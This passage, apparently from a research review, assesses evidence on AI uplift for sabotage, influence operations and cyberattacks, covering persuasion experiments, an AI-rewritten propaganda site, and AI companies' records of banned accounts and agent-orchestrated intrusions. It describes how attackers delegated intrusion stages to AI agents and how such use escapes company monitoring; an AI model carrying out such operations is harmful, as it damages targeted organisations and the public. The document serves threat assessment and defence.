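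Repeating the trial would help, but it is slow. Four major models launched while the trial was running, according to an account by one of its authors published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. The author proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. This approach suits models whose developers can tighten safeguards after release, but not open-weight models.

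The original trial also measured what novices achieve without AI, which gives researchers a baseline for judging future gains. Experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both the novices and the models.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a larger, fivefold uplift. This is a rare attempt to convert uplift into harm, though it is based on opinion. The forecasters evidently did not expect success in a laboratory to translate fully into success in causing an outbreak.

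Automation could shift the need for practical skill from the person requesting an experiment to the people running the laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the instruments. Someone using such a laboratory needs less practical skill, but people still had to build it, prepare and replace its supplies, and fix some equipment failures. Turner points out that the demonstration did not measure how much a novice would gain.

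### Sabotage and physical intrusion

Neither these biology studies nor RAND's trials measured AI's effect on sabotage or on getting into a building. The lesson most likely to apply here is that a good plan and the ability to carry it out are separate requirements. It applies best to complicated technical work, where a beginner can fail at either.

Hong and colleagues tested only part of physical work, deliberately leaving out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Their participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, permission to be there and hourly pay. Someone planning sabotage has to arrange materials and access without attracting attention, and a trial that provides both can't show whether AI makes this easier.

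A lack of skill is also less likely to prevent a crude act of vandalism, which takes far less training than eight weeks of laboratory work. The organiser's main difficulty may be finding someone willing to do it (recruited saboteurs appear in "Records of real operations"). If so, technical advice from a model would add little, even if the same model greatly helped a laboratory novice. AI might have more effect on recruiting or directing people, but these studies did not test that.

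Failure also has different consequences outside the laboratory. Participants in the laboratory could repeat a task until they succeeded or the eight weeks ran out, but a saboteur may be arrested on the first attempt, and the arrest may lead police to others. An actor who can replace people easily may accept that risk, while one who relies on a single trusted person may not.

Researchers can't fully reproduce this in an experiment. They could ask volunteers to carry out a harmless task in a building with the owner's permission, but the volunteers would know that nobody was going to prosecute them.

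## Experiments and field studies on influence operations

Influence operations involve far less physical work than sabotage. Much of the work is writing, translating and talking to people online, which AI models can do directly. Influence operations are also easier to study, because researchers can show volunteers propaganda that is already public, or have a model argue with volunteers about government policy, without putting anyone in danger.

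Success in an influence operation is hard to define. Researchers may measure how much material an operation produces, how many people see it, whether it changes their opinions, or whether it affects events such as a vote or a government decision. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election. The material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone, but researchers still disagree about what difference it made.

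High volume doesn't guarantee reach, because posts may go unread. Readers may already agree with a post, and those who change their minds may never act on their new opinion. An operation can also affect events without doing well on the other measures. For example, a forged document could change a decision even if only one minister reads it.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Volume is the easiest of these to count. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) counted it before and after a real operation adopted AI, which is rarely possible. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a network spreading pro-Russian stories. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant and score their importance.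 The researchers know this because the model's notes sometimes appeared in the published text.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that one site published from April to November 2023. After the site started using a language model, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day and drew on a wider range of sources. It had previously relied on a few highly partisan outlets, but the model could add a partisan slant to mainstream news and translate Russian state media into English.

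To measure the variety of topics, the researchers used entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of an article devoted to topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and high for one that covers many topics equally. The average rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. Because entropy is calculated for each article separately and then averaged, a site with one article entirely about sport and another entirely about war would score zero, even if it looked varied to a reader. The change in sources is therefore better evidence that the site's coverage became broader.

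In a survey, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible whichever period's articles they read. With only ten articles from each period, the choice of articles could hide a modest difference.

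This comes close to measuring uplift for a real threat actor, because the operators' earlier work serves as their baseline. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as new staff or money. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operation may have changed internally in other ways. Output had also dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that as their main comparison to avoid exaggerating the increase.

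The Hamas-led attack on Israel came 17 days after DC Weekly adopted AI and gave news sites more to write about. Wack and colleagues found that coverage of guns and crime had increased even after adjusting for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but that adjustment applies only to the topics, not to the number of articles. A similar site that hadn't adopted AI would have helped, because a rise in its output that October would have suggested that the news was a cause. DC Weekly was the only outlet in its network that claimed to be in the United States, so there was no obvious match.

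Most of the extra articles served only to make the site look like a respectable source for more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The 2.4-fold increase mostly measures growth in these supporting articles, and nobody knows whether making the site more convincing helped any of the invented stories spread.

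### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The clearest evidence on changes of opinion comes from experiments in which people talk to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the shifts in percentage points compared with that group.

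| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but the coaching did not improve their results significantly in statistical terms.

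How much AI adds depends on who would otherwise do the persuading. An organisation that already employs champion debaters would gain 4 or 5 points per conversation by using AI instead, while one with no persuaders would gain about 13. Neither figure accounts for the number of conversations an AI can hold at once.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

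An AI that has to write short posts, or pass for a person, might therefore lose much of its lead over experts. A group without experts would still gain a lot from a model that argues as well as a coached champion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence per person compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can affect behaviour as well as stated opinions, though giving up part of £1 is a small sacrifice.

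The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also found no remaining effect on donations. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

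### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Covert persuasion in everyday use had a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

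Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The two studies are compatible, because an open conversation changed opinions substantially in both. The 21 points are a change in the share of people giving an answer, while Hackenburg and colleagues' 13 are an average movement along a scale, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

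The covert effect may have been small because the policy seldom came up, or because passing remarks persuade people less than a sustained argument does. If the first explanation is right, a covert chatbot could have a larger effect on a subject that people discuss every day.

The experiment also supplied a chatbot that people used for eight weeks. Most threat actors don't have that kind of access to people, though a government or company that controls a popular chatbot does. The chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's own view, so it pushed people on opposite sides in opposite directions. A chatbot that pushed everyone the same way might move the total by about a point, which could matter in a very close vote if most voters used it.

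Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only a quarter to a half because a campaign still has to pay for people's attention, even if the conversation itself is cheap.

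*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters text messages from AI chatbots and got replies from only 1.7% of them. At that rate, texting 10,000 voters would produce 170 replies. Even if all 170 people had a full conversation and the AI achieved a 21-point shift, only about 36 would change their answer. A more persuasive model could raise that number to 170 at most, because it can't persuade people who never reply.

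### From opinions to events

People who change their minds don't always act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that measured both opinions and political behaviour, and found sizeable effects on behaviour. Citing this work, Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on opinions and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information, which are good at changing opinions, are less effective at getting people to act. A developer who tests only for changes of opinion could therefore misjudge which model is better at getting people to act.

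Tadepalli looks for an effect of AI-generated advertisements on the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have outperformed the polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is some evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and a polling error of four points could easily hide a one-point effect in either direction. A campaign advertisement made with AI is also very different from a 14-minute conversation.

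The experiments also cover only part of what influence can involve. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) counts building relationships and capturing attention as part of influence. Linch also believes that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

### Grading how far an operation spreads

Investigators who discover an influence operation rarely know how many opinions it changed, or even what its organisers wanted. Ben Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed grading operations by how far their material spreads, which investigators can observe.

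| Category | How far the operation gets |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

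Brookings, the research institute that published the scale, presents it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. This makes it quick to use, and different investigators can check each other's grades. But the categories are only a ranking, so an operation in Category Four does not necessarily have twice the impact of one in Category Two. Category Six also includes very different cases, such as a call for violence that nobody reads and a story that changes a law.

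The grade applies to the whole operation, so it doesn't show what AI added. Members of Congress repeated the yacht story, which would seem to put DC Weekly's operation in at least Category Five, but AI's known work on the site was mostly choosing and rewriting other articles. AI could also make an operation far cheaper without changing its grade.

Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence scored above Category Two. They may have persuaded almost nobody, or OpenAI may have stopped them before they could spread. OpenAI could grade only the operations it found, and the ones it missed may have been better run.

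Some operations can succeed without spreading widely. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses an operation that Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a commercial service used fake personas to promote political narratives for its clients. Anthropic suggested that such cases require measuring how operations build relationships and integrate into a community. The toolkit adds both to the analysis, along with individual conversations between people and AI. An operation that slowly wins the trust of one small community might achieve its organisers' aims without ever leaving Category One.

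### Influence timed to a disruption

All these measures start from the operation. Csernatoni and Wanless, in a July 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that governments should start from the country's whole information ecosystem, including the regulations, infrastructure and institutions that shape it. They object to treating hybrid threats as outside shocks to an otherwise healthy society. They want officials to map weaknesses across sectors, such as cybersecurity, infrastructure and the regulation of online platforms, and to find where problems are most likely to cascade into a political crisis. Many European governments have offices for hybrid threats, but most of these offices lack the authority and capacity to do this.

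This approach suits hybrid campaigns because a rumour about a power cut could do much more harm where people don't trust the electricity company. It would not by itself show what AI adds, but a regular assessment would record conditions before an incident, which researchers need for a good before-and-after comparison.

None of the studies above measured influence work timed to a cyberattack or physical disruption (observed cases appear in "Records of real operations"). Such a study would have to record what people do in the first hours or days, such as whether they follow official advice, and how long the authorities take to restore services. A survey of opinions months later would miss most of this. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found would matter much less, because a false belief can affect what someone does even if it lasts only one evening.

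The study would need to compare false messages made by AI with those made by people, with and without a disruption. Suppose that in normal conditions 5% of people ignore official advice after seeing human-made messages and 6% after seeing AI-made ones, and that during a simulated disruption the figures are 10% and 15%. AI then adds 1 percentage point in normal conditions and 5 during the disruption. The difference of 4 points is the interaction, and because it is positive, AI and the disruption are complements. A study that tested the messages only in normal conditions would measure only the 1-point effect.

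If a study divides its participants equally among these four conditions, its margin of error for the interaction is twice as large as for the average effect of AI, so it would need four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely. Adding groups that see no false messages would require still more people, but without those groups the researchers couldn't tell how many people would have ignored the advice anyway.

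Researchers can't cause a real blackout for an experiment, and volunteers in a simulated one know that their homes still have power. Exercises with simulated disinformation have a similar limitation (discussed in "Wargames and tabletop exercises"). Studying real outages avoids this problem, but rumours can spread during an outage without any hostile help. A fair baseline would be a similar outage that researchers were confident involved no influence operation.

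## Records of real operations

Experiments have to use volunteers instead of real attackers. AI companies have records of some real attackers, because people planning harmful operations often send requests to commercial models. Security companies find other traces, such as malware on a customer's computer or a server that attackers forgot to protect.

These records involve real aims, victims and defenders. But they include only operations that someone noticed, and nobody can rerun those operations without AI to see what would have changed.

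### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, the company summarised what the user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of the tactics and techniques seen in real cyberattacks. This produced 13,873 observations. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100.

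The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, but the work shifted slightly from preparing tools towards working inside networks the attacker had already entered.

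A rise of 23 percentage points among so many accounts is unlikely to be due to chance. A change in what Anthropic noticed is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed.

Suppose that a third of the people misusing a model are serious attackers in both halves of the year. In the first half, the company catches one in ten people in each group. In the second, it catches one in four of the serious attackers and still one in ten of the rest. Serious attackers' share of those caught rises from 33% to 56%, although their share of all the people misusing the model hasn't changed.

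The published percentages are as consistent with this explanation as with a real increase in risk. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by counting only the accounts that its methods from early 2025 would have caught. It also analysed only 832 of the accounts it banned, which it chose because it had enough detail to match them to the catalogue. If users who let an agent do long stretches of work leave fuller records, the sample will contain too many of them.

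### Why the risk score adds

Guru and colleagues calculate the risk score by adding the threat the actor seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Security specialists more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, for the same reason that one multiplies the probabilities of stages that must all succeed.

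Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts most deserve a defender's attention, and they give two cases in which multiplying would hide something important. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with an agent accidentally produces dangerous software. In the other, someone with clear malicious intent uses the model to write working malware, but no victim is known yet.

The table shows how this works with invented scores out of 10.

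| Account | Threat | AI's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous software, no harmful intent | 0 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Clear intent, no known victim | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Moderate on everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |

Adding the scores is particularly sensible for an AI company, which often can't see what happens after a user leaves with the model's answer. A zero for impact may mean that nobody was harmed, or only that the company doesn't know. Multiplying would make the total zero in both cases, so an operation with unknown impact would be rated as harmless.

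The disadvantage is that all three accounts in the table get the same total, although the first user doesn't intend to attack anyone. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict success. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean an account is twice as likely to succeed as one with 40, and the rise from 33% to 56% doesn't mean that more attacks succeeded.

The score doesn't measure uplift either, because it includes a judgement of how much the model contributed but no estimate of what the same person would have achieved with a search engine and their usual tools.

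### Skill, range and orchestration

Among the banned accounts, technical skill and the number of techniques used were weakly related to the risk score, although investigators have traditionally treated both as signs of a dangerous attacker. The correlation with risk was 0.27 for the number of techniques and 0.28 for technical skill. Squaring these correlations shows that each measure accounted for only about 7% or 8% of the variation in risk.

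Skill was originally part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before calculating that correlation. Otherwise they would partly have been correlating skill with itself.

Skill may still matter in a real attack, because the score doesn't measure success and the most skilled attackers may have avoided detection. How a company finds accounts can also weaken a correlation. If it mostly notices users who are either very skilled or making very alarming requests, the unskilled users in its records will mostly be the alarming ones, so skill will seem less closely related to risk than it is among attackers generally.

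The most serious case was a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to orchestration. The attackers had built scaffolding, software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to chain steps together, so that the model could carry out much of the operation by itself.

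Having an agent did not alone set these attackers apart, since 80% of all the accounts had misused Claude Code. ATT&CK doesn't yet have categories for this kind of orchestration, so an operation in which a person directed every step can look the same in the catalogue as one that an agent mostly ran. This is a compositional problem like those in Spera's proof, because a list of parts doesn't show how they fit together.

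The explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on one case, which Anthropic's investigators already knew was unusual. A better test would be to rate the orchestration of all 832 operations without looking at their risk scores, then see whether those ratings predict the scores better than skill does.

### People, existing tools and AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and considers this in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale are easier to measure than depth or harm, because investigators can time an intrusion or count its targets.

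One case from the spring of 2026 involved a single French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The work was divided roughly as follows:

- The activist chose the political targets and published the results.
- Existing resources included data that others had already leaked, publicly available software for running agents, and access to AI stolen from paying customers.
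- The AI wrote software for the activist, and agents did much of the research and checked the findings.

Anthropic tracked 42 organisations targeted by an activist and found that the activist had broken into at least 14 of them. The activist then combined the stolen information with older leaks and published services that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. This was a small hybrid campaign because it used both intrusion and the exposure of private information to pursue one political aim.

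Anthropic believes that campaigns like this would have required many skilled people only a year earlier. If so, AI has made the kind of structural change that Sigurðardóttir and Cvetko described. But this is a judgement, because nobody observed the same campaign without AI. The activist might have entered 3 of the 14 organisations without AI, or 10, and the uplift would be very different in each case. The leaked data would have been available with or without AI.

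Another case shows that an influence operation can depend heavily on an outlet that AI doesn't supply, such as a radio station. A Russian-speaking actor in the Central African Republic ran a daily propaganda operation through a local station. According to an investigative group that Anthropic cites, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner had created the station in 2017. The actor provided the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude refused the most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

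The actor also used the model to manage the station's staff. It had the model write contracts that required political loyalty and, after the actor had scored employees' articles, recommend which employees to keep. Here AI helped to direct effort, and listeners to the broadcasts would have no way of knowing.

Anthropic placed this operation in Category Four of Nimmo's Breakout Scale because local news outlets carried its material, but it placed a much larger operation by a French advertising agency in Category Two. The agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but few real people seem to have paid attention to them.

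This suggests that distribution, rather than writing, was the bottleneck. A radio station with an existing audience was more useful than thousands of extra articles. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic stopped the agency's operation before it could build an audience. However, the company found the same pattern across its nine influence cases, where most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement and the widest reach came through state media.

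### What other companies see

Anthropic sees what people ask Claude to do, but it no longer sees an influence operation once the material is published elsewhere. Other companies see different parts of an operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models, the company's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that companies call in after an intrusion.

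The group's November report describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed. Comments in the software were in Russian, and data from victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a hacking group or a state.

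Google says that attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". People still built the system and presumably decided its purpose, so the term "fully automated" needs qualification. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that the intrusions used familiar methods at a new speed and scale. The tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left traces that made them easier to catch. This fits Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was much worse at evading detection than at breaking in.

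Google's figures on previously unknown software flaws suggest that attackers had become more active by late summer. Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. This complicates Martin's observation that attacks had not risen in line with security fixes, though a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure attacks or victims. The August figure also covers only one month, and defenders who look harder will find more exploited flaws.

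The volume of AI-made material is an even less reliable guide to harm. After a software maker fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Counting them as successful uses of AI would have greatly exaggerated the threat, although defenders still had to spend time separating the working exploits from the rest.

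Microsoft screens its customers' email and monitors their computers, so it sees a great deal from the victims' side. In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) concludes that AI is making attacks faster and lowering the cost of sophisticated capabilities. It expects AI to be a "force multiplier" for malicious activity over the next year. It also finds that deceiving people remains a common way into a system, even as AI changes how fast and how widely attackers can do it. These conclusions indicate the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

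OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes threat actors adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. An organised scam network, for example, tried to use AI to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title adds that actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of the same operation.

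By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described. Together with Google's November case, this is good evidence that some attackers have moved from asking AI for help to delegating whole stages of an operation to it. It doesn't show how common this is, because Anthropic says it publishes notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Comparing the two companies' reports also mixes changes over time with differences in their users and methods.

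If an actor plans with one company's model and writes malware with another company's, neither company sees the whole operation. Occasionally, companies' evidence overlaps. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group it disrupted had used a method that Microsoft described in July 2026, based on its own investigation. This overlap helps confirm that the activity was real, but it doesn't show how much of the activity depended on AI.

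### Campaigns with several arms

Most of these records concern either intrusion or influence. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), Google's account of pro-Russian influence work, published in June, examines the two together. It reports that influence campaigns "frequently coincide" with destructive cyberattacks. For example, attackers have damaged computer systems while putting false messages of surrender on websites. In 2022, a Russian espionage group also leaked stolen material to deepen divisions in British politics.

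The summary in SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) describes influence activities as "frequently synchronized" with cyberattacks, which implies a plan. Sadowski and Wahlstrom are more cautious. They say espionage groups' use of influence tactics is important but "less frequent". They also explain that pro-Russian actors often respond separately to the same news, which can look like coordination. Actual coordination is less common.

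Some propaganda and attacks would coincide by chance. Suppose propaganda outlets introduce a new theme on 100 days of the year, and unrelated attackers strike on 20 days. If the dates are independent, the two will fall on the same day about five or six times. To show that someone planned a campaign, investigators need more overlap than chance would produce, or direct evidence such as shared staff, money or instructions.

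One arm of an apparent hybrid campaign may not exist. In February 2026 a pro-Russian group claimed to have broken into a Ukrainian government website and published screenshots. The Ukrainian government had previously said that the site doesn't store the kind of data the group claimed to have. Sadowski and Wahlstrom think the post was probably an influence operation meant to suggest a serious intrusion. A researcher who accepted the group's account would have recorded a hybrid campaign when there may have been only an influence operation.

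Sadowski and Wahlstrom also find that pro-Russian influence actors increasingly use AI for planning, research and content. But they discuss this separately from the combination of influence and cyberattacks, and none of their examples of combined operations depends on AI. Their account is good evidence that hybrid campaigns exist and that some parts of them use AI, but it provides no evidence that AI coordinates those parts or makes them more harmful together.

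### Recruited saboteurs

Hybrid campaigns also include physical sabotage, which people still carry out. In the RUSI commentary of October 2026, Datta Fasel describes Russia's growing use of inexperienced, untrained recruits whom their organisers can easily replace. Russia loses little when a recruit is arrested or an attempt fails, and she argues that it now cares less about being able to deny involvement. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that month that Russia has turned to criminals and volunteers because its traditional covert network has weakened.

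Datta Fasel argues that Russia benefits from the accumulated costs to NATO countries, which have to spend more on protection, rather than from the success of any particular operation. An analyst who counted only successful sabotage would therefore miss much of the effect. AI could increase the harm by making attempts cheaper, even if it did not make any of them more likely to succeed.

How much AI lowers the cost of an attempt depends on what the money is spent on. Suppose an organiser can afford ten attempts and spends 40% of the cost of each on planning and the rest on recruiting and paying people. If AI cut the planning cost by three quarters, each attempt would cost 70% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for about 14, only four more. The increase would be smaller if the organiser couldn't find enough recruits.

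Datta Fasel's evidence about AI comes from two separate cases in Anthropic's September report, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's findings. In one, the Russian espionage group used agents to keep its software working as defenders responded, while people chose the targets. In the other, Russia-based actors used Claude to develop software for a swarm of drones. She infers that a successful defence may no longer force an attacker to stop and work out a new approach by hand. This is reasonable for software, which an agent can change in minutes, but less so for recruits, because one who has been arrested is much harder to replace automatically.

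She also writes that there is no evidence that Russia already uses autonomous agents to run a coordinated campaign aimed at manipulating the point at which NATO would respond. Google reported the automated intrusion 18 days later. That operation involved Russian-speaking attackers, but Google did not link it to the Russian state, and it consisted only of computer intrusion. As of early December 2026, no public record appears to show an AI agent coordinating intrusion, influence and sabotage in one campaign.

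The lack of such a record is only moderately reassuring. If the organisers planned a campaign with a commercial model, the company that runs it might notice, but if they ran a model on their own computers, investigators would probably see only the separate incidents. They might not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent had chosen the timing.

### Which operations enter the record

An operation enters these records only if someone detects it, investigates it and decides to publish it. Each step can distort the result.

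Detection can make AI seem more or less important than it is. Google found that automated tools leave more traces, so investigators may catch a larger share of the operations that use them. Suppose attackers use such tools in 20% of intrusions, and investigators detect half of those but only a quarter of the others. A third of the detected intrusions will then involve the tools. But AI companies can't monitor models that people run privately. The system Google found used both commercial models and ones on the attackers' own machines, so a company that supplied one of the commercial models would have seen only part of the activity.

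Records of real operations can leave out both failures and successes. A report on notable threats is unlikely to include a novice who gives up after an hour or an expert who is never caught. If an AI company stops an operation early, the company's records can't show how much harm the operation would have done.

The companies have a commercial interest in what they report. Google and Microsoft sell security services, which customers may value more if they think the threat is growing. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from showing that they catch misuse, but not from suggesting that criminals need their products. Some findings are more believable because they conflict with these interests. For example, Anthropic had little commercial reason to disclose that four fifths of the accounts it analysed had misused its own coding agent.

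Anthropic's September report found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities. The lack of other cases might mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers couldn't get access, or that they used the models without anyone noticing.

The lack of a comparison without AI is the most serious problem, and it may get worse. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, believes every threat actor now uses AI in some way and has benefited from it. If he is right, researchers can no longer compare groups that use AI with similar groups that don't. They could compare an actor's operations before and after it adopted AI, as Wack and colleagues did for DC Weekly, but the actor's skills, targets and opponents will have changed too.

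Account bans may offer another comparison. When a company closes an attacker's accounts, the attacker loses access to at least one model on a known date. Researchers could use another company's incident records to compare the number of victims just before and just after that date. A sharp fall would suggest that AI had been helping the attacker. But an attacker might switch to a different model within hours or stop for fear of arrest, so such a study would need many cases and checks for both possibilities.

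### What attackers hand over to AI

In laboratory studies, researchers tell participants what to do and usually decide in advance which part of the work AI can help with. Real attackers make that choice themselves, so records of their operations give some evidence of whether they adopt an AI ability once it exists, a question that Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought model tests neglected.

In Anthropic's cases, people delegated a lot of technical work to AI but mostly kept control of choosing targets, making money from stolen data and reviewing the results. One Chinese-speaking group ran automated work against organisations around the world, but its members did hands-on work only against victims in China. A count of the group's targets would therefore be a poor measure of how many it seriously pursued.

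Anthropic also found that more autonomous operations aren't necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. Testing how long a model can work alone is useful, but these cases are a reason not to rank danger by the results. Autonomy seems mainly to let attackers go after more targets for less money, including some that were previously not worth the effort.

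Real cases can also establish that a combination is possible, and one well-documented case is enough. The French-speaking activist's campaign showed that one person could use AI to break into more than a dozen political organisations and build a public search service from the results, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. It doesn't show how many people have tried and failed.

The tasks attackers keep for themselves may also be a clue to where the bottlenecks are, but the clue is ambiguous. A group may choose its own targets because the model chooses them badly, or because the choice of target is the purpose of the operation and its members wouldn't hand that over however good the model became.

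## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Records of real operations seldom show how ministers, engineers and police decided what to do. Exercises let researchers watch such people respond to an invented crisis. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and discuss what they would do as a scenario unfolds. A wargame also has opposing sides, and each side's decisions change what the other faces.

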